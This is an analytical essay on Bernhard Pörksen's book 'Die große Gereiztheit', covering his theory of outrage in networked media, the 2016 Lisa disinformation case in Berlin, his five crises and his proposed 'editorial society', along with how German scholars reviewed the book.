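# Bernhard Pörksen's "Die große Gereiztheit" and its account of outrage in networked media

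## What the book claims and how it explains collective irritation

*Die große Gereiztheit* ("The Great Irritation") is a book-length essay on digital media and public debate by the German media scholar Bernhard Pörksen. Hanser published it in 2018 with the subtitle *Wege aus der kollektiven Erregung* ("Ways out of collective agitation"). Pörksen argues that networked media keep whole societies nervous, uncertain and prone to sudden anger, a condition he calls the great irritation. He divides it into five crises, of truth, discourse, authority, cosiness and reputation, and ends by proposing an "editorial society" in which everyone checks sources and relevance before publishing, as good journalists do.

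Pörksen, born in 1969, is a professor at the University of Tübingen, where the *Institute of Media Studies* lists media scandals and media ethics among his research topics. The New Institute's profile *Bernhard Pörksen* notes that he has also written on constructivism, the view that people build their picture of reality and do not simply copy it. One of his earlier books is a set of conversations with Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), and *Die große Gereiztheit* uses the vocabulary of feedback throughout.

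Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, the bpb, issued a special edition of the book. The Goldmann paperback of Pörksen's *Die große Gereiztheit* (2021) has a new preface dated spring 2021. In April 2022, Palgrave Macmillan published the English translation by Alison Rosemary Koeck and Wolfram Karl Koeck, Poerksen's *Digital Fever: Taming the Big Business of Disinformation*. The English subtitle is narrower than the German one. Pörksen discusses disinformation, but he thinks true and trivial things irritate people as well.

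### From outrage democracy to the great irritation

The core of the book's argument appeared about five years earlier in *Wir Tugendterroristen* ("We Terrorists of Virtue"), an essay for the weekly *Die Zeit* (Pörksen, 2012). The essay describes a shift from "media democracy", in which a few powerful newsrooms decide what reaches the public, to "outrage democracy", in which anyone with an internet connection and an alarming topic can start a scandal. Its main example is the 2010 resignation of Horst Köhler, Germany's federal president. A few bloggers had dug up an overlooked radio interview with him, read it as a defence of economic wars that the constitution forbids, and urged the news media by email and Twitter to cover it.

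In spring 2013, Pörksen's *Die Empörungsgesellschaft* ("The Outrage Society"), a longer version of the essay, described how the sequence of a scandal had changed. A scandal used to begin when someone broke a norm. Journalists heard of it or uncovered it, editors decided whether to publish, and the public got angry last, if at all. Now members of the public can publish first, often before anyone has checked the claim. They can also turn on the newsroom that reports a scandal, so that people get angry about the other side's anger.

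At this stage, Pörksen named three causes besides the internet: competition among news media that were losing readers and revenue, a habit of moralising every area of life, and people's taste for simple, personal stories. He added that excitement confined to the internet usually fades quickly, and that forcing a politician to resign still takes newspapers, television and radio.

Pörksen wrote in his earlier essays that rage about rage "could" become the normal state of communication, but in the 2018 book he says it has long been normal. He gives no measurement in the book's introduction that would explain his greater certainty.

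Pörksen takes his name for the mood, "die große Gereiztheit", from a chapter title in Thomas Mann's *Der Zauberberg* (*The Magic Mountain*), a novel about a sanatorium in the Swiss Alps on the eve of the First World War. In the chapter, the patients fall into venomous arguments, fits of rage and even scuffles. In the passage Pörksen quotes, bystanders sympathise with the quarrellers and give in to the frenzy themselves instead of recoiling or mediating. Pörksen reads the chapter as a story about failed isolation. The patients have withdrawn from the world, but the mood of their time reaches them anyway. He thinks digital networks have now put everybody in that position.

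### The Lisa case

Pörksen opens with a false rumour that grew into a diplomatic dispute within about two weeks. On 11 January 2016, a 13-year-old girl from a Russian-German family, whom the press called Lisa, disappeared on her way to school in the Berlin district of Marzahn. She came back about 30 hours later and falsely claimed that three foreign-looking men had abducted and raped her.

The rape allegation first appeared on a minor website for Russian expatriates in Germany, according to BAKS's *The Lisa Case* (2016), a working paper from the Federal Academy for Security Policy. By 14 January, Pörksen writes, it was circulating among Russian speakers on Facebook and Twitter, along with the accusation that politicians and the media were covering up the crime. On 15 January angry people gathered outside a refugee shelter in Marzahn; windows were broken and a security guard was injured. On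 16 January Russia's state-run Channel One broadcast a report in which its Berlin correspondent, Ivan Blagoy, presented the rape as fact and accused the police of doing nothing. Translated clips spread online and drew millions of clicks. The same day, the far-right NPD held a rally outside a Marzahn shopping centre.

On Saturday 23 January, about 700 people demonstrated in front of the Chancellery. An association of Russian Germans had called the protest, according to the Duitsland Instituut, and Bärgida, the Berlin branch of the anti-Islam Pegida movement, joined in. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, accused the German authorities of a cover-up (DW, *Lavrov backs 'teen rape' claim*, 2016). His German counterpart, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, answered that nobody had any justification for using the case as political propaganda (DW, *Don't politicize teen 'rape,' Berlin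 asks Moscow*, 2016). In *Russia's Manipulation of Germany's Refugee Problems*, Dempsey (2016) called Steinmeier's response unusually sharp for him. At the end of the month, prosecutors reported that data from the girl's phone had led investigators to an acquaintance, at whose home she had wanted to hide because of problems at school (DW, *Refugee rape case fake*, 2016).

Pörksen concludes that the affair could not have taken this course without digital media. A rumour from the edge of the public sphere reached its centre, and groups that had kept to their own sources suddenly collided. That seems right, but his retelling omits the important fact that the Berlin police denied both the abduction and the rape as early as 14 January. They repeated the denial over the following days, as DFRLab's *Lisa 2.0* (2017) shows. The correction was therefore available two days before Channel One went on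 air, but many people did not believe it, and a state broadcaster chose to ignore it.

Stefan Meister (2016), in *The "Lisa case"*, puts Russia at the centre. He sees Russian instruments working in coordination for the first time: domestic television picked up the story, foreign channels such as RT and Sputnik repeated it, social media and right-wing groups distributed it, and organisers used Facebook to call demonstrations. The foreign channels then covered the demonstrations, which brought the story into the German mainstream, and finally Lavrov took up the case. Pörksen mentions most of these actors but treats them as participants in a general frenzy, a good part of which, on Meister's reading, Russia sponsored.

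In early 2017 several pro-Kremlin outlets revived the story and wrongly presented it as vindicated, which came close to a second test of the same material. By DFRLab's count, RT's German article drew some 4,000 engagements, mostly on Facebook, and one in the tabloid *Komsomolskaya Pravda* got 76 shares. The networks were as fast and open as a year earlier, so the difference was probably the timing. The rumour had first spread in January 2016, days after the New Year's Eve assaults on women in Cologne. Police there had at first kept silent, and people were less likely than usual to believe a police denial. In his 2013 essay, Pörksen gave several causes and insisted that mass media contribute, which explains the Lisa case better than his 2018 sentence about digital media.

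### The argument, step by step

The general theory starts from the technical fact that anyone can publish almost anything once words, sounds and pictures exist as digital data and nearly everyone carries a device that can send them. Pörksen calls such media indiscreet in two senses. They expose what was private a moment ago, and they merge spheres that used to be discrete: here and there, past and present, information and emotion, original and copy. Children and adults, or the old and the young, once had more or less separate worlds of information, but now all of them can potentially see everything.

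A remark made in one setting therefore reaches people who judge it by quite different rules and can answer at once. Pörksen calls this the clash of codes, the immediate confrontation of very different ways of seeing the world. The Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan had imagined electronic media turning the planet into a "global village". In Pörksen's account, its inhabitants cannot avoid one another, and seeing so much difference overwhelms them.

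Pörksen gives several reasons why this irritates people rather than boring them or broadening their minds. They see other people's unfiltered thoughts, including the tweets of an American president. They can't be sure what is true, or who has manipulated a document and why, so they look for fixed points but soon lose each one they find. Authorities lose their standing in quick succession. And everyone half suspects that they could be the next to be exposed to the whole world, like the girl from Marzahn.

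In the last step, irritated people post, comment and share, and each reaction triggers more reactions. Pörksen calls this feedback loop outrage cybernetics. An "emotion industry" speeds it up by tracking in real time what spreads and producing more of it, while traditional media take their topics from the result.

The first two steps need little defence. The argument depends mainly on the third, the psychological claim that exposure and uncertainty make people lastingly irritable across political camps. In the introduction, Pörksen supports this claim with the Lisa case and a series of sentences beginning "we are irritated because". He grants that wars, crises and dirty election campaigns also disturb people, but does not estimate how much of the mood they would produce without the network. Separating their effects from the network's would take experiments or surveys over time, not a case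 history. The linguist Georg Weidacher (2025), in *Invective Discourse*, a review of a scholarly volume on insults, writes of the irritation that Pörksen "established or at least postulated". Judging by the introduction, "postulated" is more accurate.

The loop also doesn't explain why outrage subsides. The Lisa case dominated German headlines for two weeks, by Meister's count, and then faded, although excitement should keep growing if every reaction feeds the next. Pörksen offered part of an explanation in 2013, when he observed that outrage dies down if the mass media do not take it up, but he does not build this into the theory he sketches in the introduction.

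In the 2021 preface, Pörksen gives a stronger economic explanation for the amplification. He writes that Twitter, Facebook and YouTube favor what is interesting over what is relevant, on the principle that whatever stirs emotion works. Emotion holds attention, attention produces data, and the companies sell advertisers the use of that data. He describes the present as an interregnum in which everyone has a voice, a few corporations own the places where people use it, and the old media order survives with damaged authority.

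Pörksen has thus shifted the economic blame over the years, from newspapers eager for readers in 2012, to an emotion industry in 2018, to the platforms themselves. This shift affects which remedies are possible. People can do little about irritation caused by being connected except train themselves to bear it, but somebody could change the platforms' system of rewards if it causes much of the damage.

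### How much of this is new

Pörksen anticipates the objection that writers have announced an epochal break with almost every new medium, including the printing press, the telegraph, radio and television. He calls such announcements a genre of excited commentary that tends to overlook continuity. He also concedes that every medium has given societies new ways to stir up and sustain emotion.

Pörksen replies that the physical materials of earlier media limited their reach, because paper, film and tape decay and are kept in particular places. Events could be forgotten or disappear into libraries, and he speaks of a "mercy of forgetting", perhaps sometimes undeserved. Digital media have absorbed the older media and their ability to record, but without these limits. A passing remark can become permanent, and millions of people across the world can see it at the same time, each interpreting it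 through their own culture or ideology.

The Lisa case supports Pörksen's point. Agitators presented an amateur video as proof, although it had nothing to do with the girl and had been online since 2009. They could hardly have done this with a tape decaying in somebody's drawer.

But the reply covers only storage and reach, and does not show that the mood is new. Pörksen's title weakens the case for novelty, since Mann's patients were greatly irritated without a network. Revierpassagen (2026), a regional culture blog, reports in a review of a book by the journalist Axel Hacke that Sigmund Freud and others were already diagnosing a widespread "nervous irritability" around 1900. This does not refute Pörksen's claim that the mechanism is new, but he would need a comparison across time to show that people are more irritable than they were, or irritable for a different reason.

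Pörksen also does not want to be read as a technological determinist, who believes that media dictate how people behave. He says he offers no theory of victims and compares media environments to a flexible corset, inside which a person can still move responsibly or irresponsibly. Nor does he want to be read as a blanket pessimist. The ease of exposure that ruins an unknown person's name also lets victims accuse their tormentors and can bring down a despot, and he wants readers to treat the five crises as open decisions.

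These assurances seem to conflict with his claims that nobody could escape the digital bouts of fever even if they wanted to, and that indiscreet media "programme" the clash of codes. The claims are compatible if he means that people have little control over what reaches them but a good deal over what they pass on. That reading fits his remedy, since the editorial society depends largely on teaching people to stop and check before they publish.

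## The five crises: truth, discourse, authority, cosiness and reputation

Pörksen gives each crisis a chapter and traces all five to newsrooms and other institutions losing much of their control over what becomes visible. This loss affects what people can be sure of, how they argue, whom they look up to, how calmly they live and what strangers think of them. He calls each crisis two-faced, which implies that each also has a benefit, but he is far more specific about some benefits than others.

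### Truth

Pörksen thinks it is now hard, and often impossible in principle, to decide what is true. He blames forged pictures and videos, paid trolls (people who provoke or mislead for money), intelligence services, fake profiles and social bots (programs that pose as users). The older media order had also supported the everyday idea of truth, largely unnoticed, because newsrooms acted as gatekeepers, deciding what reached the public, and documents were more stable than digital files.

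The chapter opens with a part called "The modern Turing test" in both the original and the bpb edition. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to decide whether machines should count as intelligent. A person exchanges messages with a partner she can't see or hear, which may be a human or a machine. Turing argued that if she takes a machine for a human, she has to grant that it is intelligent.

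Pörksen's recent example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that it had passed the Turing test. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, objected that it had fooled only 33 per cent of the judges. Turing had predicted that machines would fool people 30 per cent of the time by the year 2000, but he never set that figure as a pass mark.

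Whether Goostman was intelligent hardly matters to Pörksen's argument. He mentions an old objection to the test, that a machine's success reveals much more about how badly people judge where a message comes from than about the machine. Everyone on the internet is in the interrogator's position, because they see words, pictures and a profile and have to guess who or what is behind them.

The comparison works for fake profiles but less well for rumours. In the Lisa case, the false rape allegation that Pörksen uses to open the book, the girl and the television correspondent who presented her story as fact were both real people. Checking who was behind the story would therefore not have exposed it as false.

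A smaller episode from the same affair fits better. At a rally of the far-right NPD, a woman who called herself Lisa's cousin wept over what the girl had supposedly suffered. Various media then hinted that relatives who appeared in public might be actors. Pörksen says nobody can verify this, and he treats the hint as a symptom, because people had begun to wonder whether what they were watching was staged. By then, people who were right about the main point had also begun to suspect fakery.

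This episode also helps answer a factual objection to his list of causes. In a statement for the German parliament's commission of inquiry on AI, the computer scientist Florian Gallwitz reported that the bot experts he contacted could not name a single specific social bot. He added that studies often count any account with more than 50 tweets a day as a bot, although many people post more than that. If he is right, bots did much less to cause the crisis than Pörksen supposed. But the chapter's subtitle is "felt manipulation" ("the suspicion of manipulation" in the English edition), and people can suspect bots whether or not there are any.

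In a 2018 essay, *Die neuen Wahrheitskriege* ("The New Truth Wars"), Pörksen explains how an invented claim gains credibility. People copy it, link to the copies and quote one another until its source is obscure, and it moves from the fringe to the centre of public debate. He calls this information laundering, and also devotes part of the book's truth chapter to it. His example in the essay is "Pizzagate", the false story that leading American Democrats ran a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. Social networks make laundering easier because they present everything in the same way, so a lie can appear beside the truth with no sign of which is more reliable.

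Pörksen does not conclude that facts no longer count. The Society for the German Language chose "postfaktisch" ("post-factual") as its word of the year for 2016. *Krise der Faktizität?*, an article in the journal *Prokla*, quotes the society's reasons, which were that politics was increasingly about emotions instead of facts and that growing parts of the population disliked "those up there" so much that they would accept even obvious lies.

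Pörksen rejects the label "post-factual age" and sees the fear of such an age as another sign of insecurity. *Review Bernhard Pörksen* (Johach, 2019) summarises his argument that there was never an era of facts to leave behind, since false reports and deliberate disinformation have always existed. The difference now is how fast reports spread and lose their original context. Pörksen regards truth as a construct that varies with its time but is by no means arbitrary, and thinks finding it now takes more work.

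Pörksen can hold both views without contradiction, because truth may be harder to find while people want it as much as ever. But he also quotes an exception, a commenter on a far-right website who declared that "it is war", that wars call for propaganda, and that Lisa stood for countless other victims even if nobody had raped her. The commenter had stopped needing the truth, which is very close to what the society described. One comment can't characterize a whole era, but Pörksen's explanation, that people are unsure what to believe, doesn't account for it.

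The benefit of this crisis is the hardest to find. The best candidate comes from Pörksen's constructivism. His co-author Heinz von Foerster, whom the Nazis classed as a "quarter Jew", survived their rule in Berlin and valued doubt as a medicine against dogma. A public that doubts official certainties has some protection against dogma. Pörksen knows that doubt can also be a weapon. In the essay he accuses Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin of doubting everything their opponents say and nothing they say themselves. The method, which he traces to the tobacco industry, is to attack the real experts, build up false ones, and then celebrate the resulting doubt while pushing one's own dogma.

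### Discourse

The second crisis concerns how people argue. Pörksen sees very rapid shifts in the limits of what people can say in public and what they can agree on. Established journalism is losing influence in many countries, and anybody can easily spread a radical or hateful message. In the essay he adds that the United States had nearly five people in public relations for every journalist, and that the public relations workers earned considerably more. Google and Facebook took about 60 cents of each advertising dollar, money that newsrooms had once used for reporting.

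Pörksen had already described this outrage democracy in 2012. According to Johach, he describes communication on social media as neglected and loutish. The irritation has also spread to commentators on public debate, who see the abuse and fear that communication is sliding into anarchy. Their alarm adds to the nervousness they describe.

Pörksen calls the networked many a fifth power, alongside the "fourth power" of journalism. In his talk *Die fünfte Gewalt. Die Macht der vernetzten Vielen* ("The Fifth Power: The Power of the Networked Many"), he says they change what journalists report on, criticise the media, correct prevailing opinion, form protest communities and influence states and companies. Much of this is the benefit of the discourse crisis. For example, readers who spot a newsroom's mistake can point it out publicly without relying on that newsroom to print their letter.

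Pörksen ends the chapter by discussing the power of "connectives" (*Konnektive*), a play on "collective". The word suits groups whose members share a cause and a network but not necessarily an organisation. In the introduction he says that anyone can band together with others in this way, and that the resulting power may be politically effective or merely felt.

It is less clear how much the networked many can do without older organisations. The protesters who gathered outside the Chancellery for Lisa depended on an association and on Russian state television, although they looked at first like a connective, with T-shirts reading "Lisa, we are with you" and signs reading "Today my child, tomorrow yours". The bloggers in the Köhler affair had likewise depended on the established media. In both cases, the networked many mattered because of their link to more powerful actors, whom they either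 spurred to act or were mobilised by.

In *The Fifth Estate*, William H. Dutton takes a more hopeful view of the fifth power. He argues that networked individuals can hold governments and other institutions to account, and he defends them against critics who see only fake news and populism. Jay Rosen, a professor of journalism at New York University, warns in his endorsement of the English edition of Pörksen's book that others can organise the fifth power to reject and discredit journalists' work. Pörksen's term is useful as a description because it covers both possibilities, but it doesn't help predict which will happen.

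### Authority

Pörksen argues that authority always depends partly on controlling information. Leaders keep their distance, stage appearances without interruption, employ discreet public relations and tidy up the past. Digital media make each of these harder. A smartphone can record an unguarded moment, and a shaming blog can keep it in view. Pörksen calls such media instruments of systematic disappointment, a pun in German, where *Enttäuschung* ("disappointment") also suggests the end of a deception.

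Pörksen's examples in the chapter on authority are politicians. People who recently seemed beyond dispute turn out to be ordinary, inconsistent and fallible, simply because the public sees more of them. Their authority then rests on a fragile agreement that may not last long, and holding office no longer guarantees it. The same exposure can also be beneficial when it topples a dangerous charismatic leader, since such leaders need to control information too.

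Pörksen asks who will replace the old role models and leaves the question open. The next stars may be heroes of ordinariness, whom people like because they seem approachable, or authenticity may take the place of authority. He also considers "heroes of negativity", who impress their followers by attacking moral standards.

This last type, of which Trump is an obvious example, is a problem for the theory. In the 2018 essay, Pörksen mentions up to 71 distortions of fact in a one-hour Trump speech. Trump's faults were highly visible, yet he won the election. Pörksen's statement that indiscreet media "pulverise" authority, aura and charisma is therefore too general. Visibility destroys the authority of people whose followers expect them to be faultless, but it may even help someone whose followers enjoy the offence.

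Secrecy can damage authority as much as exposure does. The Cologne police controlled information after New Year's Eve, as Pörksen says authorities must, but when the facts came out, their earlier silence made the Berlin police's denial in the Lisa case harder to believe. An authority that admits its mistakes early might lose some of its aura but keep more trust. Pörksen's account of authority depends so much on distance and staging that it hardly allows for this possibility.

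### Cosiness

The fourth crisis is that of cosiness (*Behaglichkeit*), the comfort of living among familiar things without having to look at everybody else's lives. Pörksen thinks networked people have lost it. They see wealth, poverty and bloody protest, and sometimes live footage of attacks or videos of torture. Local conflicts grow out of proportion because people far away join in. Many then long for silence and sign up for a "digital detox".

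Pörksen developed this chapter in opposition to the filter bubble, one of the best-known ideas about the internet, which the American activist Eli Pariser introduced in 2011. Pariser argued that search engines and social networks learn what each user likes and choose information to match, so that each user sees a unique selection and rarely meets a disturbing view. Bruns (2019) notes in *Filter bubble* that people have treated such bubbles as a critical condition for Brexit and the rise of Trump.

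Pörksen thinks Pariser's account of filter bubbles, in which users see too little disagreement and become too comfortable, cannot be right in a densely networked society. Bubbles break easily, he writes, and news of every kind floods in. The result is a filter clash, in which people keep encountering views they would once never have encountered and lose their comfort because they see so much disagreement.

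Pörksen and Pariser are partly talking about different things. Tichy (2018), in *On Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and the Possibility of Education*, points out that for Pariser a bubble depends on users not knowing that somebody has selected their information. A reader of a partisan newspaper at least chose it. A flood of news does not solve this problem, since a person can see many opposing posts and still not know what an algorithm has left out.

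Tichy has a stronger objection, based on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. People in an epistemic bubble have not heard the other side, so exposure to it is enough to solve the problem, but it changes little in an echo chamber, where people have already learned to distrust the other side. Tichy says that Pörksen's argument may rule out bubbles but not echo chambers, and that separate communities can exist amid a flood of information.

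The Lisa case supports this objection. People were still demonstrating nine days after the police first denied the crime. Some of them may have missed the denial, but the central accusation was that police, politicians and the media were covering up a crime, and making it required some idea of what the police were saying. The accusers knew the opposing view but distrusted its source, so they took the denial as further evidence of a cover-up.

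Tichy goes too far, however, when he says that distrust keeps contrary information out and so prevents any irritation. The protesters were extremely irritated, in large part because of the official version. Filter clash explains why they encountered that version, and the echo chamber explains why it didn't change their minds. Together, the two ideas explain the anger better than either does alone, because people have little to be angry about if they have heard nothing from the other side, and can accept a correction if they trust it.

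Later research on exposure fits Pörksen's account better than Pariser's. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025), a paper on two experiments in Germany and the United States, notes that the past decade's evidence challenges the idea that recommendation algorithms mainly produce uniform surroundings. Studies do suggest that using algorithmic platforms may make people more polarised, but whether ideological filtering of the news causes this was still an open question because strict causal tests were lacking. Pörksen would expect polarisation without isolation, but distrust could also produce it, so the finding does not show which explanation is right.

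Pörksen does not want people to restore their comfort by looking away. He calls the chapter's final part "The false praise of ignorance", and in the introduction he attacks media theorists who treat distant suffering as mere spectacle. People really bleed, he writes, whether or not a shaky phone video reaches the privileged. The benefit of this crisis is that these people become harder to overlook. He does not estimate how often seeing them leads viewers to help rather than just feel worse.

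### Reputation

Scandals in the mass media used to require a prominent person. Journalists speak of *Fallhöhe*, the height from which somebody falls, and the media would report a minister's affair but not a neighbour's. Pörksen argues that everyone's reputation is now at risk, however little power or fame they have, because members of the public can expose an unknown person on a shaming site or a social network, and traditional mass media can spread the story further. The attackers' arguments are sometimes good and sometimes bad.

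Pörksen uses Lisa as his example in the introduction. The public learned about her lie, but also that two men had earlier committed an offence against her that had nothing to do with the supposed kidnapping. Pörksen repeats this information in his retelling.

The loss of private space runs through the chapters on authority and reputation, though Pörksen does not treat it as a separate crisis. In the introduction he writes that zones of invisibility are shrinking, along with the retreats where people can behave without self-consciousness. Politicians lose the backstage area where they could prepare a public face. Private individuals can no longer assume that a mistake will stay among the people who know them. The second loss seems worse, because a 13-year-old has not chosen public life, as a politician has, and lacks the staff that politicians usually have to answer for them.

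The benefit is also more concrete here than in any other crisis. Victims can publicly shame their tormentors without first having to convince an editor. But the Lisa case shows how closely this benefit depends on the crisis of truth. When her story began to spread, she looked like a victim accusing her attackers, with supporters making sure that the authorities could not ignore her, which is exactly what Pörksen welcomes. The accusation was false, but it took the same form as a true one, so only an investigation could show this.

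## The editorial society, and how German reviewers judged the book

In the editorial society, Pörksen's remedy, everyone would do a small part of the investigators' work before posting or forwarding a story like Lisa's. Pörksen promises ways out in the book's subtitle, but the chapter on this remedy takes up only 33 of the 218 pages.

### Why journalism is the model

In the introduction to the bpb edition, Pörksen writes that how to judge a source, research a claim and select information fairly used to be questions for journalists, but now concern everybody because anyone can publish. Journalists already have routines for answering them, and at their best they publish only what has passed their checks. Pörksen values these routines partly because they protect people from their own wish to have their beliefs confirmed. He quotes the journalism scholar Horst Pöttker, who wants good journalism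 to train people in openness until it becomes second nature.

In *Desinformation tötet* ("Disinformation Kills"), a 2022 essay for World Press Freedom Day, Pörksen concedes that journalists often fall short of their ideals, and that they too copy one another, chase clicks and stage pointless scandals. But he thinks those ideals contain an ethic for everyone, and he lists five rules: check first and publish later, analyse your sources, hear the other side, go by relevance and proportion, and be sceptical.

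Pörksen calls the ability to judge and publish information in this way media maturity (*Medienmündigkeit*). In German, a *mündig* person has come of age and can speak for themselves, and Kant defined enlightenment as the way out of a self-inflicted immaturity (*Unmündigkeit*). The word fits Pörksen's remark in the introduction that society is going through a "mental puberty" in its use of new media. In the 2021 preface, he writes that people now have power over media but not yet the maturity to go with it.

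The rules may not work well outside a newsroom. Journalists follow them partly because their employer pays for the time that checking takes, an editor reads the piece before it appears, and the paper's reputation suffers if it is wrong. Someone scrolling on a phone has no editor and loses very little by being wrong. Pörksen wants everyone to adopt journalists' norms without the organisation that helps journalists keep to them.

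### Deciding whether to share a video

Suppose a woman in Marzahn opens Facebook on the evening of 17 January 2016. A friend has shared a shaky clip in which young foreigners brag about a gang rape, with a comment saying that this is what Berlin has come to and that the press is keeping quiet. Agitators did circulate this clip during the Lisa case.

She follows the first rule and waits. Next she looks for the source. Her friend only passed the clip on, so she searches for older copies. She finds that the clip has been online since 2009, so it can't show what happened to a girl in January 2016 or what refugees who arrived in 2015 have done. To hear the other side, she looks up what the police have said and finds that they denied the abduction and the rape three days ago.

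Proportion also matters. Even if the clip were new and the boast true, it would be evidence against a few men, which belongs with the police, and would reveal little about the country as a whole. Finally, she can be sceptical of her own reaction, since she is frightened for her daughter and the clip fits what she already believed. So she does not share it. She might also write under her friend's post that the video is seven years old, which could do more good than another police statement because her friend knows her.

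This case suits Pörksen's argument because anyone could settle it by looking up one date. If nobody had uploaded the clip before, her search would have found nothing, and she could not have told whether it was new or just obscure. Under the rules, she would then have to keep it to herself. That is usually wise, but if everyone did it, a witness's genuine video of a crime would not spread far either.

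The rules also fail if she distrusts the police, because the denial then means little to her. "Be sceptical" may even mislead her, since the people who demonstrated outside the Chancellery thought they were the sceptics. None of the five rules helps her decide whom to believe when two sides contradict each other and she can't check for herself.

Authentic footage is a different problem from false reports. Pörksen reports in the 2022 essay that TikTok users first met false reports and Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine an average of 40 minutes after installing the app. But they also saw many real explosions and shootings. Footage of a real shooting passes every test of the source, so the decision whether to share it depends on relevance and proportion, about which careful people disagree. Pörksen's list also has no rule about the people shown. Editors would ask whether a dying man's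 family should find him on the internet, and ordinary users ought to ask this too, especially given what Pörksen writes about reputation.

### A school subject

Pörksen does not expect people to pick up these habits by themselves, so he wants schools to teach them as a separate subject. He is scathing about existing media education, which he describes as a few seminars and the latest gadgets, planned on far too small a scale. The new subject would combine media history, media practice, the analysis of power and what he calls the applied science of error. It would draw on ethics, social psychology and computer science as well as media studies.

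The example of the woman with the video shows why the mixture makes sense. With practice, she would learn to find the older copies. Studying error would help her notice that she wanted the clip to be true. Analysing power might lead her to ask who gains when she shares it and why the platform showed it to her. A course that taught only the technical part would leave out why people skip the check.

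It would also be slow, because the sixteen federal states control education in Germany, and pupils who start the subject at 12 will be adults before anyone can see much effect on public debate. Most of the people who marched for Lisa had left school long ago. Pörksen says in the 2022 essay that people must train their judgement outside school as well, and he sees a "grassroots revolution" under way. The association Journalismus macht Schule (roughly "Journalism Goes to School") reported visits to thousands of schools since 2019, and journalists and teachers, many of them unpaid, were also giving courses at universities and adult education centres. This shows that people are willing to teach media maturity, but not whether their pupils share fewer falsehoods afterwards.

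### Journalists and platforms

Pörksen also asks journalists to explain how they work and to talk with their audience as equals, which he calls dialogic journalism. Johach quotes the phrase he uses to describe this, a "less asymmetrically organised pact" between journalists and their audience. The idea follows from the rise of the fifth power. If readers can publish corrections and attacks anyway, a newsroom does better to answer them than to pretend that it still controls the conversation.

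Dialogue with readers could have helped a little in the Lisa case. A reporter could have explained what the police had checked, what they still didn't know and why they were withholding details about a 13-year-old. That would have given a doubtful reader more information than a bare denial, but it would hardly have persuaded someone who believed the reporter was part of the plot. Dialogue is also expensive, because answering thousands of readers takes staff, and Pörksen himself says newsrooms have been losing the advertising money that paid their wages.

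Finally, the platforms would have to disclose their operating principles. Pörksen suggests a platform council modelled on the German Press Council, in which associations of publishers and journalists judge complaints about newspapers and can issue public reprimands. A platform council would publicly discuss how companies moderate posts and handle political advertising and disinformation, and users could appeal to it against particular decisions.

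The attraction is that no government gets to decide what people may say. Openness about the rules would also help Pörksen's mature user judge a platform roughly as she judges a source. But the comparison with newspapers is weak. When the Press Council reprimands a paper, everybody can read the article. A platform shows each user something different, so the council would need the company's data to know what it was judging.

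Money is the bigger obstacle. If platforms earn their money by stirring emotion, as Pörksen says in the 2021 preface, a council that can only reprimand them is asking them to give up income voluntarily. Pörksen seems to have recognized this weakness. A year later, he wrote that there were still no tested ways to regulate platforms that would seriously limit hate speech and false reports while protecting free communication.

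### Two scholarly reviews

The newspaper *Die Welt* put the book on its list of the best non-fiction for March 2018, and scholars began to review it that summer.

Rademacher (2018), in *Bernhard Pörksen: Die große Gereiztheit*, a review for the media-ethics journal *Communicatio Socialis*, most liked the book's remedy, the editorial society, which he calls a "wonderful utopia". He stresses that the public is meant to develop its standards in dialogue with journalism, not to replace it. He also admires the writing. His reservation is that communication specialists will already know much of the content, though by no means all.

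This need not count against a book for general readers, and Rademacher does not hold it against Pörksen. He sees Pörksen as someone who began with studies of far-right communication and constructivism, has carried both projects further, and now reaches far more readers than most of his colleagues. But the reservation matters for anyone who wants to use the book as evidence. If much of it skilfully presents what scholars had already worked out, its popularity is no further evidence for their findings, and readers have to go back to the original research to judge how well supported those findings are.

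Johach's review appeared in 2019 in *Fromm Forum*, a journal devoted to the ideas of the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. He finds the book well founded on how communication has changed and on the need for education, but he has two complaints.

Johach objects that most of the examples come from the United States, but he does not treat this as a refutation because similar things may well be happening in Europe. It is a bigger problem than he allows, because Pörksen writes about whole societies and then proposes remedies for Germany, a school subject and a body similar to the German Press Council. American television is far more partisan than German television, and most Germans use their country's large public broadcasters, so outrage that took hold in the United States might have met more resistance in Germany. The Lisa case is German, but it only partly makes up for the shortage of German examples,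 since Russian state television did much to spread the story.

Johach's more serious complaint is that Pörksen says too little about the institutions behind the excitement. He points out that the school subject and the new journalism appeal to the sense of responsibility of individuals and of one profession. Only the duties for platforms address the structure, namely the algorithms that filter information and the private monopolies that own them. He thinks Pörksen emphasizes autonomy and personal responsibility so much that his criticism of that structure is insufficient.

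Johach's example is Cambridge Analytica, the firm that obtained the data of masses of Facebook users. He says platform power is hardly visible in everyday use until such a scandal breaks. But the story broke in mid-March 2018, when Pörksen's book was already on sale. The book also does address business, and about 13 pages of the fourth chapter deal with the rise of an "emotion and excitement industry". However, the introduction describes this industry in a way that fits websites that chase clicks better than it fits the companies that decide what goes viral. Johach is therefore largely right, and the 2021 preface, which is much sharper about monopolies and their incentives, reads almost like an answer to him.

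Readers abroad could easily get the same one-sided impression. In an endorsement for the English edition, *Digital Fever*, former California governor Jerry Brown wrote that there is a way forward but "only if schools utterly transform learning". This is advertising, not a review, but it shows how completely a focus on schools can leave out the platform council. Florența Toader, a Romanian communication scholar, writes that people in Germany have largely appreciated Pörksen's work on new media (Toader (2025), in *Book Review Digital Fever*). The two German reviews are consistent with her account, though two reviews are too few to confirm it.

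### Is it naive?

Critics have praised the educational vision but also called it naive. Pörksen anticipated this criticism at the end of his introduction, where he writes that demanding education means believing in other people's abilities and trusting them to develop, instead of getting lost in talk of hopelessness. He goes further in the 2022 essay, arguing that every idea of education is a bet on the better argument until there is absolutely final proof that the bet has failed.

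The editorial society is a strong principle for a democracy, because anyone who thinks that ordinary people can't learn to judge information has to name somebody who will judge it for them, and the old gatekeepers made plenty of mistakes. It is much weaker as a forecast, because people may be able to check a story and not want to. Training in source criticism would not have helped the far-right commenter who no longer cared whether Lisa's story was true. Pörksen more or less admits this when he writes that there is still no effective way to deal with professional "bullshitters", spin doctors and dictators who rely on propaganda.

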